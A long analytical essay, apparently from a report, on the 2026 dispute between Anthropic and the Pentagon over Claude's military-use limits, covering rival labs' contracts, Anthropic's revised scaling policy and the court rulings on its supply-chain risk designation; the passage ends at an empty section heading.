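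The order was narrower in another respect: Anthropic's other models remained available, so many customers could keep working with an older version of Claude. It is unclear how much revenue the company lost. At May's run rate, Anthropic was bringing in almost $130 million a day, so losing 5% of its revenue for 18 days would have cost about $116 million, more than the Pentagon agreement was worth per year.

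The outage also had a clear end. According to MeriTalk, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users on 27 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exports of the models no longer needed a license. Customers who had lost the models in June knew why and could use them again in July. By contrast, a company that had quietly dropped Anthropic from its list of possible suppliers in March would not have come back automatically, and Anthropic might never have known it was on the list.

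## Whether the pressure changed labs' safety red lines

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. Even a threat that cost the company little money could have changed what AI labs forbid. Anthropic might have given way, or rival labs might have seen how the government treated Anthropic and accepted terms they would otherwise have refused. Labs might also stop proposing limits, which would be harder to notice because there would be no dispute.

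### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, more than five weeks before the press reported any threat to Anthropic's partners, Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders a new AI strategy. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

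Hegseth's main concern was speed. He described military AI as a race in which moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He also wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of public release. A supplier with its own rules could slow this down if the military had to discuss each new use with it.

Lawfare traces the whole dispute to this memorandum. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's contract had no "all lawful uses" term, and such explicit language is unusual in defense contracts. The Pentagon was therefore asking Anthropic to change a contract already in force, but it planned to ask the same of every supplier.

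This makes the rivals' decisions harder to interpret, because a lab that accepted the term might have feared being treated as Anthropic was, or might simply have wanted to sell to a customer that had announced what it would buy.

### Anthropic kept its two limits

Anthropic did not change its red lines. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) describes emails between Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, which came out in court at the end of June. Amodei ruled out the same two uses throughout the exchange.

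Axios reported on 16 February that Anthropic was willing to loosen its other terms. The Pentagon had therefore got most of what it wanted through months of ordinary bargaining before anyone publicly threatened Anthropic's partners, and it gained nothing more from the threat.

Anthropic may have refused out of conviction, or because it expected to lose less than its lawyers told the court. It might also have lost staff if it had given way. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) mentions unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon at all. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to refuse, because its sales were growing fast and large partners stayed. A lab that earned half its income from defense contractors might have decided differently.

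### The pledge to pause

Anthropic did drop a different safety commitment that month. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0 omitted that promise.

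One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

The company also argued that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. The federal government had by then shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth. An Anthropic executive also gave TIME a commercial reason, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead",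 according to Semafor.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a distinction between what it would do whatever its rivals did and what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish safety goals, grade its own progress, and issue a risk report every three to six months. It said the goals were not "hard commitments".

The meeting with Hegseth almost certainly did not cause this change. Anthropic released the policy together with a risk report and a list of goals, which it could hardly have written in a day. More importantly, the pledge covered what Anthropic would build and release, not what customers could do with Claude, so dropping it gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for.

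The dispute could still have influenced Anthropic more gradually. The company had been negotiating with the Pentagon for months, and executives already in a damaging fight with the government may be less willing to keep a burdensome promise elsewhere. Anthropic did blame an "anti-regulatory political climate", though it did not mention the Pentagon. Dated drafts would be much better evidence than the publication date. If a draft from autumn 2025 already lacked the pledge, the January memorandum and the threats that followed could not have caused its removal.

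### What xAI agreed

Before the dispute became public, xAI, OpenAI and Google had all agreed to lift their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. This mattered little, because people would mostly use the models there to make PowerPoint slides, according to a source. Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported the source's comment. The harder questions about weapons and surveillance arose on classified systems, where Claude was still the only model available.

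Elon Musk's company xAI signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its model, Grok. The known terms contain no limit beyond the law.

Fear of being treated like Anthropic probably had little to do with xAI's acceptance of the standard. On 15 February, the day before the threat to Anthropic's partners became public, an official told Axios that one of the three rivals had already accepted it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) later identified that lab as xAI. Musk had mocked rivals' approaches to safety as "woke", so xAI may not have felt it was giving anything up.

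### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's post. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, listed three red lines. The Pentagon could not use OpenAI's technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

The contract language it published is weaker than that list. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon dropped its human control requirement for a weapon, and no law or regulation imposed one, the clause would not bar the system from independently directing that weapon.

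A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that the published terms did not stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control has no date. This soon mattered because in June the president ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to update that directive within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

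*OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an article by the news site Transformer, called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a stronger clause that forbids intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

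The part about purchased data is a real concession, because US agencies can often buy information they would need a warrant to collect themselves. This was one of the gaps in the law that worried Anthropic. But the clause covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so a search aimed at foreigners that also collected many Americans' data might not breach it.

OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the model in the cloud, uses its own filters, and has security-cleared engineers working alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon, which the agreement does not allow. This should keep the model out of a drone that has to fly without a connection, but it would not physically prevent the military from using the cloud model to pick targets for a different system.

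Outsiders cannot check how much control OpenAI has. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract documents that the news site obtained by suing the government. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment.

The Pentagon had wanted special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to another document described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer first said this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. If they are right, OpenAI refused one of the Pentagon's requests.

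### What Google and later signatories agreed

Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April, two months after Hegseth's post. It lets the Pentagon use the Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The agreement also says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

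However, the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

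On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* reports that several of them said their contracts contained guardrails. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft and Amazon were still selling Claude to other customers, so they could accept the Pentagon's terms for their own services without dropping Anthropic.

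| Lab | Agreement for classified use | What the Pentagon may do | Known limits | What the limits depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Original contract, before the dispute | Anything outside the lab's restrictions | No mass surveillance of Americans; no fully autonomous lethal weapons | Contract |
| xAI | Reported 23 February 2026 | "All lawful use" | None beyond the law | Existing law |
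| OpenAI | 27 February, amended 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate domestic surveillance; no independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Contract, existing law and policy, cloud-only use and the lab's own filters |
| Google | 27 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight | Contract wording of disputed force, with filters that the government can ask Google to change |

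A lab has trouble checking whether the military follows limits that exist only in writing. The Intercept notes that when Amodei was asked whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's filters could in principle detect a forbidden use as it happens. They are also more intrusive for the Pentagon, because a filter can stop a task in the middle of an operation.

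### Fear or the wish for a contract

The model of the lab's decision can separate the two explanations if it includes the state's own business. Let C be the yearly profit a lab expects from the government contract. As before, E is the profit it expects to lose through partners by refusing, and W is what its red line is worth to it. Without a threat to partners, the lab gives way if C is greater than W. With a threat, it gives way if C + E is greater than W. The threat therefore changes the outcome only if

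C < W < C + E

Suppose the contract would earn a lab $40 million a year, and the lab fears losing another $200 million through partners if it refuses (both figures are invented). A lab that values its red line at $30 million signs with or without the threat. A lab that values it at $100 million signs only because of the threat, and one that values it at $300 million refuses. The first two labs sign the same contract, so an outsider cannot tell them apart.

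Some evidence suggests that officials hoped to frighten other labs. In February, Axios reported that an unidentified person saw the dispute as "a useful way to set the tone" for talks with them. Sources also said then that it was far from certain that OpenAI and Google would accept the Pentagon's standard for classified work. Eight days after that report, OpenAI signed a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed".

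But OpenAI also had an opportunity, because the Pentagon was about to remove the only model on its classified networks and urgently needed another. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the conflict, asked the government to offer every lab the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic. It might have said these things out of fear, or because it wanted the work without appearing to take advantage of a rival.

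Fear does not explain the sequence of terms very well. If it had been the main cause, the lab that signed on the day of the threat should have given up the most. That lab, OpenAI, kept control of its filters and won stronger wording on surveillance three days later. Google accepted weaker terms, even though it signed a month after Judge Lin had blocked many of the government's measures. Fear may still have played some part, because one designation was still in force and Google had had longer to see what could happen to a lab that refused.

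The labs' policies had also been moving in this direction for years. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. By contrast, eight law firms settled in 2025 without any order against them and with no government contract to win, so fear explains their decisions much better than it explains the labs'.

The Pentagon's ordinary leverage as a customer probably explains most of the terms the rival labs signed. The threat may have hurried OpenAI and made it harder for labs to bargain together, because each could see that the Pentagon was willing to replace a supplier that refused.

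### The same term for civilian agencies

Officials also tried to put similar language into contracts outside the Pentagon. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, released a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose".

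The draft went further than the Pentagon's January memorandum in one respect. It required that the system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It did not require a lab to retrain its model, so a refusal learned in training could remain, but the lab would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own usage policy.

The draft would also have affected labs without a government contract. Suppose a consulting firm sells the Department of Labor a research tool built on Claude. The firm would have been responsible for making sure Anthropic followed the clause. If Anthropic would not agree, the firm's easiest solution would have been to use another lab's model. A contract term can push partners away from a lab with red lines even when no official threatens anyone.

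Industry objected, and GSA issued a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new license covers only the purposes and work described in each contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says the license is also limited to the model's commercially available features. Neither law firm's summary mentions the ban on refusals, so it is unclear whether the revised clause keeps it. GSA took comments on the revised clause until 3 August.

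The retreat suggests that companies can resist such terms more easily when the government proposes a general rule, because they can comment together and none of them has to refuse alone. GSA may also have been less determined than Hegseth, since civilian agencies seldom need to do things that AI labs forbid.

Trump's memorandum of 6 June on AI and national security gave agencies another way to pressure suppliers. Under it, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. It also bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. The contract rule is vague enough to make a cautious lab wonder whether refusing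 a few requests could count as a pattern.

### Limits that labs never propose

The most lasting effect could be that new labs never adopt some red lines. One might leave a ban on autonomous targeting out of its terms because its lawyers remember what happened to Anthropic. No official would have to contact the lab, and there would be no earlier version of its terms for comparison.

Established labs still talk about limits. Google said in April that it remained committed to a "consensus" against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". In September OpenAI repeated its three red lines and said they were in its signed agreement. These statements show that labs still see some value in having limits. They are weaker evidence of what the limits forbid, since a lab can announce a red line and also sign a contract that defers to the law.

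A lab can also set a limit by choosing its projects. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. OpenAI joined the contest only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of target selection. Nobody punished either company, perhaps because the Pentagon could choose another bidder. Declining one project challenges the military much less than forbidding a use of a model it already depends on.

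Some suppliers may have little ability to enforce usage limits. Nvidia and Reflection AI promote open models, which customers can run on their own computers. The developer can write limits into the license, but it cannot easily see or stop what the customer does. If the Pentagon moves its work to such models, a lab's usage policy will matter less, whatever other labs decide.

Employees are one source of pressure in the other direction. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed a letter during the dispute, Townhall reports, and more than 600 Google employees signed one to their chief executive about the classified deal. Turner said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but Google signed it. In 2018 a staff revolt had led Google to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, so employees seem to have lost some of their influence. Letters may still raise W,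 because executives learn from them that some staff could leave.

The best way to detect missing limits would be to compare many labs' usage policies before and after February 2026, including those of labs that do not sell to the government. If only government suppliers removed or omitted restrictions, purchasing terms would be the likely cause. If labs that have defense contractors as customers but no government business also did so, fear of losing those customers would be a more plausible explanation.

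### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the chief executive of an AI lab. If each supplier sets its own rules, an operation could be allowed with one company's software and forbidden with another's. A democracy's armed forces would then partly depend on the moral views of a few unelected executives.

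Some people deeply suspicious of military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies were making decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

The practical argument is that the military needs tools it can rely on. Officials told Axios that both of Anthropic's limits had large gray areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Suppose analysts want to search the messages of 10,000 people who have contacted a foreign arms dealer, some of them American. The Pentagon might call this foreign intelligence, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance. A commander with an hour to act cannot wait for the two sides' lawyers to agree. Even if a supplier promises never to invoke a limit, the limit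 still creates a risk, because the supplier might change its mind or come under new management.

These are good reasons not to buy Claude, but the Pentagon was always free not to buy it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes Lin's ruling of 27 August this way. A customer and a supplier can each reject the other's terms. A CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) likewise says that Lin thought the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers. Once the military has chosen another supplier, Anthropic has no veto over anything the military does.

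The reply is weaker when there is no good substitute. In February, Claude was the only model on the classified networks, and an official admitted that competing models were "just behind" for specialized government work. If the military had refused to buy, it would have lost a capability it was using. But this is a reason to allow time for a transition and find a second supplier. The Pentagon gave itself that time and soon found several other suppliers.

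The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI also complicates the argument about reliability. OpenAI says it controls filters that can block requests as they arrive, while Anthropic's two limits existed only in its contract. If the Pentagon mainly feared that software would fail during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement looks at least as risky as Anthropic's. The Pentagon could answer that it had less reason to expect a conflict with OpenAI, which had accepted its standard of lawful use. That would mean it objected less to a supplier having technical control than to one claiming the right to set limits stricter than the law.

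An "all lawful uses" term also leaves less of the decision to elected officials than it seems to. Congress had passed no specific limits on military AI by late April, when advocates were hoping to add some to the annual defense bill. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted a "five-second rule" to give a human operator time to consider a weapon's decision. Without such laws, much of what counts as lawful depends on Pentagon directives, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A lab's red line is a poor substitute for legislation, but it restricts only that lab's product, and the government can buy another lab's.

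### Which red lines are most exposed

Officials have no reason to object to a limit that doesn't restrict anything the state wants to do, such as a lab's ban on the public using its model to design a biological weapon. OpenAI's ban on "social credit" scores caused no known dispute. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the company's tools for it, which helps explain why the Pentagon agreed to a written limit. Limits on weapons are more likely to come under pressure, because they could rule out something the military expects to need.

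A limit is also harder to keep if rivals do not share it. Once xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard, another lab that refused would lose the contract and could only delay the military, which would do the same things with a different model. If all four labs had insisted on the same two limits in January, the Pentagon would have had to compromise, wait for another supplier or use legal compulsion, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. But a joint refusal by competitors could raise antitrust problems.

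Customers can protect a red line if they value it enough to buy from a lab because of it. Many consumers and businesses have an interest in a ban on domestic surveillance, since it is partly about their own data, but few companies choose an office chatbot because of its developer's policy on autonomous weapons. The publicity in February brought Claude new users, but a lab cannot count on front-page coverage for a technical restriction, such as one on how a model ranks targets.

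The pledge to pause shows that a lab can drop a limit without any threat to its partners. Keeping the pledge could have delayed Anthropic by months, its rivals had no equally strict rule, and few customers would have paid more for Claude because of it. Anthropic said it ended the pledge because of competition, uncertain tests and a lack of government support. The two limits on military use were much less of a burden in normal times, and the public could easily understand them. A restriction that is more burdensome and harder for the public to understand, such as a rule that a human must review every target a model suggests, would probably be among the first that a lab gave up in private negotiations.

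## Whether court rulings and official reassurance bring partners back

A customer that dropped Claude out of fear of the Pentagon might return if a court forbade officials to punish it, or if officials promised not to. Such court orders are fairly rare. US officials have a longer history of making such promises, mostly to banks they urged to resume lawful business with sanctioned countries.

### Bantam Books and Vullo

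The American rule against government pressure through third parties comes from a case about paperbacks in Rhode Island, which created a commission in the 1950s to protect young people from obscene books. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited later to ask what they had done about the list. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies, so adults could no longer get them from it either.

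In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that sending the lists was unconstitutional censorship, although the wholesaler was legally free to ignore them. The Court let four publishers sue partly because a wholesaler that loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court itself. Kreimer later described the same imbalance on the internet.

The Court applied the rule to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which had been investigating insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. Some were illegal in New York. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to the NRA, she offered to go easy on Lloyd's other violations if it stopped insuring gun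 groups. In April she sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later paid fines and agreed not to offer NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was legal.

The justices unanimously let the NRA's claim go ahead. Under their test, an official violates the First Amendment if her conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress someone's speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. Vullo could condemn the NRA and urge companies to leave it, but she could not offer them leniency for doing so.

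By this test, Hegseth's post looks much more like coercion than Senator Lieberman's appeal to WikiLeaks' hosts. Hegseth controlled military contracts and phrased his post as an order, while Lieberman had no direct power over the companies' business and announced no penalty. Yet in both cases companies cut ties with the targeted supplier or customer, so officials can drive partners away without resorting to unlawful coercion.

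The rule protects speech, so it also does little for a company like Kaspersky, whose problem was its exposure to Russian law. Even when the rule applies, the target has to prove that officials caused its loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court rejected a case by social media users because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removal of their posts. A lab whose customer leaves for unexplained "business reasons" could have the same difficulty.

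Winning can also take years. The NRA sued in 2018 and won in the Supreme Court in 2024. In July 2025, a lower court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### The March injunction and the August ruling

Anthropic won its first order much faster. On 26 March 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She quoted *Vullo* once, but decided the free speech claim under the related rule against retaliation. Under that rule, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech.

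The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking. Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's own memo to determine why it had taken them. In the memo, Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", although a hostile press campaign does not make software easier to sabotage. Lin also found that Anthropic would probably win on three other grounds: it had received no advance notice or chance to respond, section 3252 did not cover its conduct, and the Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would fail.

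Lin issued a final ruling on 27 August. By then the court had the government's full file of reasons, and she wrote that "the record is slim". According to CCIA, she ruled for Anthropic on every claim except the claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, and she called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security". Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI.

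### The September ruling

The second designation, under section 4713, stayed in force throughout. Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend it, but the judges refused on 8 April, though they agreed to hear the case quickly. According to a summary of the case, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

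On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to monitor, "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this applied only to hostile states and other bad actors. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the words more broadly. According to CCIA, he took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive.

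For example, suppose a company sells the army trucks with a speed limiter that it openly refuses to remove. Even if the company sincerely wants to prevent accidents, an army convoy under fire would still be stuck at 50 miles an hour, and on Katsas's reading the statute addresses that risk. The majority also thought judges should defer to the Pentagon about such dangers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance them.

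Judge Karen Henderson thought the statute was about deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Many software companies could fit that description, since licenses commonly restrict what a customer may do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's debates suggest a narrower purpose.

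The majority rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims too. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice after the exclusion and a fair chance to contest it satisfied due process. The judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the designation had harmed the company, but they saw no causal link between the advocacy and the designation. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's argument that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term.

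### How both rulings can stand

Both judgments can be in force at once because they concern different measures, which Congress sent to different courts.

| Measure | Decision | What it means for partners |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic | Permanently blocked in August | No duty to leave |
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Permanently blocked in August | Agencies may use Claude, but need not |
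| Section 3252 designation | Permanently blocked in August | No duty under this statute |
| Section 4713 designation | Upheld in September | Contractors must keep Claude out of covered Pentagon work |

The judges' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas's timeline is a good argument, but Lin drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same one. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's usage limits since March 2025 and, in her view, objected to them as a security threat only after Anthropic made the dispute public. Two things changed on 26 February, when Anthropic issued a statement that refused a term under a deadline and publicly criticized the demand. Because both happened at once, it is impossible to tell from the dates which one the Pentagon was punishing.

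The scope of the measures is more informative. A refused contract term can explain an exclusion from military work, but not a ban on unrelated business. Lin was reviewing the wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

If the September ruling survives, officials can exclude a lab that openly keeps a safety red line, as long as their reason is the contract term and not the lab's speech. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. A lab that keeps quiet would give up the kind of publicity that brought Anthropic new users.

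On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the panel or the full court. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, but those cases don't show how often it denies such requests. Even if the court rehears the case, the designation stays in force unless the judges also suspend it.

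### What an injunction cannot do

Lin's orders bind only the government and anyone acting together with it. A bank that has decided to buy a different chatbot may still do so for any lawful reason, or for no reason.

The model of the partner's decision suggests that many firms would. The invented software firm, with $40 million at stake (L), a yearly gain of $0.6 million from the lab's product (V) and a switching cost of $0.2 million (S), left if it put the chance of punishment above 2%. Once it has left, going back means paying to switch a second time, so over a single year it returns only if

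p × L < V − S

That puts its threshold for returning at 1% (0.4 / 40), half its threshold for leaving. Suppose a court ruling lowers the firm's estimate from 3% to 1.5%. Because 1.5% falls between the two thresholds, the firm stays with whichever provider it is already using, Claude or the rival. A firm whose V and S are equal would not return within the year even if the risk fell to zero. The gap between the thresholds is narrower for firms that plan over several years, because they can spread the cost of switching, but an order that arrives before partners leave should always be more effective than the same order a month later.

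A case from Illinois supports the same conclusion. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site with an adult section. Both stopped within days. That November, a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop threatening the card companies and to send them a copy of its order, but they are not known to have resumed handling Backpage's payments. A typical AI lab could expect a better chance of winning partners back, because Backpage was an unusually unattractive customer and federal authorities shut it down in 2018.

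Money damages could make up for lost customers, but a company in Anthropic's position has little chance of getting them. The law under which Anthropic challenged the agencies' actions does not provide for damages. In 2022 the Supreme Court also refused to let people sue individual federal officers for damages over retaliation for speech. Vullo could be sued for damages because she worked for a state. The government may therefore pay nothing except legal fees when a federal official's unlawful threat scares away a company's customers.

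### What contractors heard after the rulings

Right after the first rulings, the legal position was fairly clear. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* told contractors that they could do commercial business with Anthropic and still work for the military, as long as they did not use Claude in specific Pentagon work. The administration was reportedly obeying Lin's injunction, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece critical of the designation.

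By July, contractors were receiving much broader demands. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes requests to identify and remove Anthropic's products and certify their absence. Offices within the same agency sent different forms with different deadlines. Some main contractors then wrote their own versions for subcontractors, so a firm that supplied several of them could receive several incompatible certificates in one week.

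Some of these forms went far beyond what the designation required. Questionnaires covered whether a subcontractor planned to use Anthropic's products. One kind of certificate let a subcontractor either confirm, after a comprehensive audit of its internal systems and its own suppliers, that it had no Anthropic products, or commit to removing them all by a fixed date. It had no option for a firm that used Claude only for commercial customers. Some requests came under contracts that did not contain the relevant clause.

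This is good evidence that flow-down widens a ban, because Mayer Brown's lawyers had seen the documents. They do not say how common the broadest forms were, and firms with simple forms had less reason to call a lawyer. Still, all this happened more than three months after the government told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

Mayer Brown advised contractors to answer the questionnaires narrowly, naming the contract, clause and product and explaining any commercial use they meant to continue. If a request seemed to cover the whole company, the firm advised asking for its legal basis before making an irreversible change. Many questionnaires cited the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer could be a crime.

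Proving compliance can cost a contractor more than it gains from using Claude. Suppose a contractor gains $0.6 million a year from using Claude in its commercial work but must spend $0.8 million a year on separate systems and audits to prove that Claude is never used in its Pentagon work. It will drop Claude everywhere, even if it is certain that the commercial use is legal and that nobody will punish it. Better court rulings cannot change that decision, but a simpler way to certify the separation could.

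The boundary of Pentagon work was also not entirely clear. After the March injunction, A&O Shearman warned in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* that an aggressive reading of the contract clause for section 4713 might cover software written with Claude that ends up in a Pentagon system. The government had conceded that section 3252 did not cover this. So a contractor that stopped its programmers from using Claude was guarding against a plausible reading of its contract.

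The law firm Blank Rome's advice to contractors shows how attitudes changed. When the ban was still only a possibility, the firm's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban* advised against hasty action "based on social media announcements alone". After the D.C. Circuit's decision, its lawyers recommended several steps, including assessing whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

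Assessing a complete exit stops short of recommending one. But the ban's scope had not changed since March, and it had never covered a contractor's non-military business. The September ruling only made the ban more likely to last, which gives a contractor more reason to pay for a permanent replacement in its military work. Once the contractor has bought that replacement, using it everywhere costs little more.

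### Iran in 2016

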